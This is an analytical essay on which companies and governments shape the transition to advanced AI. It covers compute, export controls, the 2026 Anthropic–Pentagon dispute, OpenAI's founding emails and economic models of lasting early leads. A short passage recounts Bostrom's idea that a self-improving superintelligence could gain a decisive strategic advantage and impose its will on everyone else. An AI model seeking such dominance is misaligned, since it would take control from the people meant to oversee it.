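# Who shapes the transition to advanced AI: early position, competition and the case for backing better actors

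## The argument, step by step

A small number of companies and governments build, fund and regulate the most capable AI, and their decisions affect people who have no say in them. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to work with them on "protocols and standards" for future models, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

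One common argument is that states, companies and groups that already have influence over AI will tend to set its course, that competition among them leaves everybody fewer choices, and that it is therefore worth a good deal of effort to make sure the major players are benevolent, or at least not malevolent. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do most of the work skilled people do, including AI research, and so can change the economy and the balance of power. The "transition" is the period in which people build such AI, spread it and make lasting decisions about it.

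### The seven steps

1. A few actors hold most of the means of shaping advanced AI. An early-placed actor is a state, company or group that has important means of this kind before the decisive choices come. The means include chips and skilled staff, and also legal powers like the one Washington used in June 2026.
2. Their position lasts until the decisive choices. A lead that rivals can erase in a few months gives its holder little say over a choice that arrives years later.
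3. Competition narrows what they and others can choose. Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to move faster or take more risk because others may get there first. A company that would like six more months of testing may release its model now, for fear that a rival will take its customers.
4. So the most probable path through the transition is the one that these actors set.
5. Their values and their care change the outcome. Values are what an actor is trying to bring about, and care is the trouble it takes to avoid accidents on the way.
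6. Outsiders can influence who these actors are, or how they act, more easily than they can replace them. The outsiders include voters, employees, investors, customers and the governments of smaller countries.
7. So outsiders should push for major players that are benevolent, or at least non-malevolent. A malevolent actor is one disposed to harm others or to dominate them without regard for their interests.

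The steps are different kinds of claims, and evidence that bears on one may be useless for another. Steps 1 and 6 are both empirical, but step 6 is much harder to check. Anyone with good enough data can count the chips, models and money for step 1, whereas step 6 compares two things that outsiders might attempt, and there are few cases to study. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an idea of how much there is to examine. It covers the key actors, their levers over AI, and the ways other people might influence how those actors use them.

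Step 2 mixes observation with theory. Researchers can measure how long past leads lasted, but to project one forward they need to explain why early advantages grow or shrink. Step 3 starts from theory, chiefly game-theoretic models of races, which researchers test against the behavior of real companies and governments. Step 4 is an inference from the first three, and it is easy to read too much into it because the most probable of many paths may still be improbable. For example, a path with a 30 percent chance is the most likely of eight if the other seven have a 10 percent chance each.

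Step 5 is the first to include a value judgement. It combines the causal claim that different people in the same position would have produced a different result with the judgement that some results are better than others. Step 7 is a recommendation, which does not follow from the first six steps alone. Anyone who accepts it must also have some view of what benevolence is and believe that pushing for benevolence will not make matters worse, for instance by speeding everyone up.

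People who make this argument usually also assume, without saying so, that someone will build advanced AI whatever they themselves do. Without this assumption, they would naturally compare a careful developer with no developer at all, and the careful developer might look like a needless risk.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing AI often shift between three claims: that the leaders will decide how the transition goes, that competition will decide it, and that the leaders ought to decide it. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

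The claim that the leaders will decide is a forecast about power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a small number of technology customers so that they could find and repair faults in widely used software. Anthropic chose which companies got access, and the rest of the industry had to accept its choice. Waters observed in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that software companies without access were suddenly at a disadvantage, because rivals could tell customers that Mythos had vetted their products.

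A different forecast is that competition will decide what happens, and that the leaders are hardly freer than anyone else. They must keep pace or lose their lead, so the outcome depends much more on the pressures of the race than on their character. The Mythos release can also be read this way. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Waters quotes, thought Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone in any case. Waters himself thought it impossible to tell from outside how much such limits were due to economic self-interest and how much to caution.

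Taken to extremes, the two forecasts contradict each other. If competition determines everything, step 5 is false because replacing a reckless leader with a careful one changes nothing, while step 3 adds nothing to the argument if competition has no effect. The seven steps are consistent only if competition removes some of the leaders' choices and leaves others that matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes roughly this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, while granting that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

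A forecast cannot establish that the leaders ought to decide, because that is a claim about legitimacy. Someone may be quite sure that a few executives and officials will settle the matter and still think it wrong that they should. Not all the leaders make the claim, either. In its June statement, Anthropic protested against the government's order but repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Segal concluded in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the question of whether the firms or the state should govern AI remains unanswered. Step 7 is compatible with either answer, since a person who wants elected governments to decide may still prefer that the companies be decent in the meantime.

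### How companies build frontier AI

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. Today's frontier models use deep learning, in which engineers design large networks of adjustable numbers instead of writing out a system's abilities by hand. As OpenAI (2015) put it when announcing its founding, these networks can "twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data.

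A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next predictions are slightly better. Later stages reward the model for giving useful answers and finishing tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. The developer can then run many copies of the finished model at once.

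All this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which depends on specialised chips and electricity. It also takes data, and people who can turn compute and data into a working model. Most of the other inputs can be bought. Many leaders of frontier companies rely on scaling laws, the finding that performance rises at predictable rates as models, datasets and compute grow. Segal notes that other researchers doubt that scaling will lead to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every domain.

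The balance among these ingredients has shifted since OpenAI began. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released largely through a lawsuit between two of the founders, includes a February 2016 email from the research director, Ilya Sutskever. He told colleagues that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were well worth getting but less important. Later that year, Microsoft's draft terms offered OpenAI $60 million of compute for $10 million. By 2024, private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion, on Segal's figures, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Few organisations can raise money on that scale, and even fewer can also hire the people to spend it well.

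AI research is skilled work, and most of it happens on computers. A researcher thinks of a change, writes the code, runs an experiment and reads the results, and AI can take over more and more of that cycle. In recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. Each better model speeds up research, so the next one arrives sooner.

Simple arithmetic shows why people disagree so widely about where this leads. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to build, and each generation cuts the time for the next by a third. Successive generations then take twelve months, eight, a little over five and so on, and an endless series of them would take only three years in total. Real progress couldn't continue that way for long, because experiments take time and chip factories take years to build. But if each advance is harder to find than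 the last by just enough to cancel out the help from better AI, every generation still takes twelve months.

During 2026 Amodei went from predicting recursive self-improvement to reporting that it had begun. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously, a passage Lockwood quotes in online notes on the essay. By June, Amodei reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models that could barely produce a coherent line of code four years earlier were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and gave this as a reason to slow down.

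Self-improvement matters most at step 2 of the seven. If the best models speed up the development of better ones, whoever has the best models may widen their lead. Segal expects that if self-improvement combined with enormous costs in energy, chips and capital, the countries now trying to follow the United States and China would never catch up.

### Where the argument came from

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could improve both its hardware and its own source code, and might emerge from roughly human-level AI within days. The first one might therefore have no rival, which would give it what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The outcome would then depend on the goals its makers had given it.

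Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought the makers of a superintelligence could fail in two ways. They might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it, or they might mean well but specify its goals wrongly. The pairing of values with care in step 5 comes from this distinction. Bostrom also thought someone would probably build superintelligence eventually if it was feasible. He recommended developing it with great care and as soon as possible, partly because it could help against other dangers. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, arranged the experts' guesses as a chain of questions, including whether a global hegemon would emerge and whether it would be "malevolent or benevolent".

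OpenAI's founders turned the worry into a plan. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, and that if so, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Both emails are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

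The public announcement in December 2015 had no such clause. OpenAI presented itself as a non-profit and looked forward to a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above self-interest. Within days, in *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI* (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who gets to define a good outcome.

The founders had two remedies in mind, which were in tension. One was a trustworthy leader. The other was to spread AI so widely that many agents of about equal ability could keep any bad one in check, as co-founder Greg Brockman told a magazine's fact checker in March 2016. By then Sutskever had already told the others that they should become less open as advanced AI drew near, so that no unscrupulous actor with a lot of hardware could copy their work. The founders also saw DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a rival from the start. Musk wrote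 of "extreme mental stress" over it and agreed to raise pay to whatever level good researchers required.

In 2017 the founders began to suspect one another as well. Musk wanted to be chief executive, but Brockman and Sutskever objected that the proposed structure could give one person "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to ABC News in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI was their term for AI that outperforms people in every area. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", according to *OpenAI Email Archives*. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and concluded that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

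Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 for similar reasons. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the business a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei also hopes for a race to the top, in which a careful developer leads its competitors to adopt safer practices. This works best when the careful developer is in the lead, but Amodei concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

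Over time, the fear about who would build advanced AI first shifted from a company to a country. Amodei opposes a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and by the same reasoning any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments have meanwhile begun to treat access to particular models as something for the state to decide. The June directive was the first known American use of export controls on a single frontier model for national security, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Within weeks, China's Ministry of Commerce was discussing with technology companies whether to ban exports of the companies' best models, Business Standard's *AI export curbs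 blur the line between security and mercantilism* reported.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind expressed support. President Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global AI governance.

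## Who holds the means of shaping advanced AI

An actor has a position only in relation to a particular choice. It has one if it holds something the choice depends on, can use or withhold it in time, and would be hard to replace before the choice has to be made. A company with a billion users may have no say over a treaty that two governments negotiate in secret, and a supplier whose customers can switch next month has less say than one would expect from its sales.

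Some actors have the power to start something, some to block it, and some to set the terms on which it goes ahead. In AI, Google comes closest to having the power to start something, because it has its own laboratory, designs its own chips and, at the end of 2025, held more AI compute than any other company, according to the research group Epoch AI. The US government can block Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, from selling its advanced chips to China, because Nvidia needs a licence to do so. Anthropic had the power to set terms while the American military used its Claude models under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

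Many more actors are involved but have no power to shape events. When the government broke with Anthropic over that policy in February 2026, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These customers could decide only whether to keep using Claude, not how the dispute would unfold.

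Very few actors can gather every input for a frontier model and also get permission to build it. Many more can hold up advanced AI at one point or another, because anyone who controls a single input that the builder cannot replace can stop the work.

### Compute, capital and the other means

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

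OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 615,000. The order of the first two is uncertain because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

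Together the five used about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the worldwide total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Much of the rest serves cloud customers, or the systems that choose advertisements and posts at Google and Meta. The owners could therefore move a great deal of compute into frontier AI without buying new chips, if they thought it worth the business they would lose.

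OpenAI rents computing power (compute) mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google therefore supplies a direct rival of its own AI laboratory. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has also begun to rent compute to Anthropic and Google. A supplier could raise its price or decline to renew, but it would lose one of its largest customers, and the customers protect themselves by renting from several suppliers.

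Ownership figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth continues steadily at that rate, chips sold in the latest twelve months make up about 60 percent of all compute ever sold. Control over where next year's chips go may therefore matter more than ownership of existing chips.

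A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. None of the three builds frontier models, but each could delay all the companies that do.

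Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent the year before. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

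Chinese developers have far less money to work with than American ones. *US vs China*, a data website that credits Stanford's index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out Chinese state spending. The revenue gap is also large, though. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

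The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute or money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists the leading Chinese laboratories among the developers that compete globally with fewer resources. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are months behind the best closed ones. A count of chips understates what a good team can do, because skill can make up for some missing hardware. Stanford HAI describes a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches SpaceXAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers chose and cleaned their data better, though those benchmarks don't cover everything frontier models can do.

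The United States has a less clear advantage in electricity and buildings. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so power is not its main shortage. Huawei has built an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

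Skilled staff are harder to keep than any other means of shaping advanced AI, since they can leave and take their knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. They also move between government and industry. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

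OpenAI has about a billion users, who bring in revenue but also use compute. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving them and half to research and training. Having many users does not by itself give a company the power to start anything, and users who can switch to a rival in an afternoon give it little lasting influence over the future.

Legal authority belongs to governments, although companies can set terms by contract. The US government can license exports, choose what it buys and, under the Defense Production Act, compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. The Chinese state has similar authority at home. Companies own most of China's AI compute, but the state can press them to buy Chinese chips.

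| Actor | Main means | What it needs from others | Chief power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Export licences, military contracts, legal orders | Models and compute | Block, set terms |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Frontier models, staff, users | Rented compute, outside capital | Start, set terms |
| Google | Frontier models, compute, its own chip designs | Chip manufacturing | Start |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Compute to rent out | Chips, large tenants | Set terms |
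| Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Chip design, manufacturing, machines | One another, export permission | Block |
| Chinese state | Law and industrial policy at home | Foreign chip tools and memory | Block, set terms |
| Chinese developers | Competitive models, staff | Scarce chips | Start, on a smaller scale |

### How export controls work, and what limits them

Export controls restrict what suppliers can sell in order to limit what their customers can get. The US government has no authority over a developer in Beijing, but it can restrict Nvidia's sales, and its rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A ban on sales hurts the customer only if nobody else can supply the same thing, so the controls concentrate on the best chips, the machines that make them and the memory that goes into them.

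*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that US export controls on chips target AI more than the chip trade. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and experts CSIS cites think the number could rise into the millions by 2030. If they are right, a country short of chips will face a larger shortage with each generation of models.

A shortage of one component can hold back a whole industry. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI estimates that even with foreign stockpiles, slower substitutes and smuggled memory, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. IFP, another American think tank, wants Washington to go further and bar all exports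 to China of the immersion lithography tools needed to make advanced chips.

Washington can use the same licences to set terms for sales as well as to block them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had cleared for that market, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Forkast reported that officials review each application and that the conditions include independent laboratory tests and caps on shipments.

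Smugglers and intermediaries weaken the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Huawei also violated the rules by obtaining more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. These dies are the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its AI chips. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad without importing chips.

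China can also turn down the terms. H200 shipments stalled while Beijing pushed its companies towards Chinese hardware, and Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). By keeping Nvidia out, American controls may have given Huawei a protected market. The controls also become less effective over time, because Chinese manufacturers expect to make more of the scarce memory by 2030. Because the controls act on inputs, they cannot guarantee an equally large lead in models. Chinese developers have about a tenth of the world's compute but are only months behind.

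### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a satisfied Anthropic customer until 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout. These facts come from the undisputed part of the order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

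In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control.

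The department mainly argued that the law and the elected government should set the limits of military action, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also worried that officers would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, recalled the company saying this at a meeting in December. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

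On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might compromise military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

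On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. The first law, Section 3252, concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin held that a company openly bargaining over its terms was not one. But she held that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

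The government won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that a supplier's motive is irrelevant, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation.

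The judges disagreed about the danger as well as the wording. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has it, and that the military tests each new model first. The majority in Washington considered what Anthropic could build into the next model. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared a defence system might "fail to engage", because the company was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

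Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work.

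So far the state has controlled what it buys, and it can shut Anthropic out of military work. But the department still doesn't have Claude without restrictions, as it asked, and Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the department as a customer. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet investors still put $81.3 billion into its shares.

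The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers, as Hegseth told the company in February. Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position as the sole supplier. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the department's close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

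OpenAI says its military contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". If OpenAI's limits do bind, the department objected less to the limits than to Anthropic claiming the right to insist on them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

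Procurement also shows little about what a state can do, because a company can still sell to everyone else when the government declines to buy. The export order of June 2026 went beyond the government's own purchases, and Anthropic complied with it. American courts have limited how far officials can go in punishing a company, but they have not given any company a right to defy a lawful order.

### Who holds power inside an organisation

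US officials acted against Anthropic and worked with it at the same time. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos while the department was removing Claude. The president and the secretary could overrule their negotiator, and a judge could overrule part of what they did, but nobody made the whole government follow one policy.

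AI companies differ in who controls them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes through a special class of shares, so neither the board nor other investors can easily remove him. Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Anthropic created a trust to choose some of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

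Formal power over an AI company may have little effect if those who hold it cannot replace the company's staff or compute, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of compute, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

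Investors had less visible influence on Anthropic's dispute. The measures worried some of them, while others, including the Omidyar Network, filed a brief supporting the company. Public shareholders may prove less patient. On November 20, the day after the listing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, while its shares were falling back towards the offer price, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It is unclear how much his remarks contributed to the fall, but a public listing gives officials another way to put pressure on a company.

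Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their own names, although their employers were competing for the same military work. Both companies kept their contracts. Signing a brief did not give these employees the blocking power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together and had jobs waiting elsewhere.

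## Whether an early lead lasts

Step 2 of the argument holds only if the actors who have the chips, money and staff today still have an edge when the decisive choices come. Economists have long studied whether early leads last in ordinary markets, using two ideas that are easy to confuse.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit an actor gets from acting before its rivals. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces it to three main sources. A pioneer may gain experience or patents that others lack, it may take scarce inputs such as the best sites, and its customers may find it hard or expensive to switch.

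A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on early events, sometimes small ones. Those events need not favour whoever was first. When IBM was designing its personal computer in 1980, Digital Research sold the most widely used operating system for small computers, but the two companies failed to reach a deal and IBM went to Microsoft. Microsoft was a latecomer to operating systems, but it dominated them for decades.

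Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Google's early work still shapes how others build AI, so an actor can influence how AI develops for years after losing its lead.

### Increasing returns and the urn

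*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, explains how small events can have large effects. A technology has increasing returns when each new user makes it more attractive to the next, for instance because producers learn to make it better or because people want equipment that works with their neighbours'. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B improves faster. With 50 adoptions each, A would be worth 15 and B 19. Everybody still picks A, because each person compares the two technologies as they are now, and B has not yet improved.

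A simple mathematical model starts with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same pattern holds after any number of draws, with every possible count of red draws equally likely. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before the first draw, the expected value of that long-run share is 1/2.

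If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black. The expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the expected final share in this urn always equals the current share. The chance that red ends up with a majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Later draws matter far less. If the urn holds 501 balls of each colour after 1,000 draws, one more red draw raises the expected final share of red only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

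Black still wins a majority a quarter of the time after a first red draw, so an early lead in this urn helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a majority. Arthur, working with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, showed that in other urns, one colour ends up with almost everything if the leading colour's chance of being drawn is higher than its share, whereas the urn drifts back towards an even split if that chance is lower. Whether an early lead in AI lasts therefore depends a good deal on whether having the best model now makes a developer more or less likely to build the next one than its current position alone would suggest.

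### Keyboards and failed pioneers

The best-known case of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that it became the standard through early accidents. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

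Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably run them himself. A 1956 government study found that typists gained at least as much from extra practice on the keyboard they already knew as from retraining on Dvorak's. Liebowitz and Margolis think people do abandon an inferior standard when the gain is worth the cost of switching.

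Both sides accept that the layout has lasted. They disagree about whether it is worse than the alternative, but step 2 does not depend on that. The case still supports step 2 less than it seems to, because the layout outlasted the lead of Remington, the company that first sold it. Underwood took first place in typewriters from Remington in the early twentieth century.

Companies that open up a market often fail in it. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used records from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Of the pioneers, 47 percent failed, and their average market share was 10 percent. Earlier research had made pioneers look much stronger because its surveys left out companies that had failed and let successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers.

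Other figures from the same study are less discouraging for today's AI companies. Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the companies that led their markets early in the growth phase. These companies entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but only 8 percent of them failed, and their average market share was 28 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble early leaders more than pioneers, since others had worked on language models for years before either company existed. But most of the 50 categories in the study were consumer goods, which can't help design their successors as AI systems might.

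### What makes an AI lead grow

Better models bring in paying customers, and AI developers spend the revenue on compute for the next model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Followers can also get money for compute from investors who expect them to catch up.

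Users give a developer information as well as money. The developer can see where people correct its model or give up on it, and can train the next version to do better. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback while a model is in service, which is hard to do with a model that other people download and run. But the developer that has the users, and so gets the data, may not have the best model. Chinese developers release their models sooner after training than OpenAI and Anthropic do. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, this could favour them if self-improvement turns out to need user data.

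AI that does AI research could matter more than either. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that compute leads to better algorithms because researchers need it to run experiments, and that this loop will tighten as models do more of the research. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they strengthen export controls and stop distillation. Anthropic has an interest in both measures because they would hold back its competitors.

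Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion five days later. They doubt that self-improvement will produce a lasting lead, because most technologies have diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity will limit how fast anyone can progress. They also see few network effects in AI, since a chatbot, unlike a telephone, is just as useful to someone when nobody else has one.

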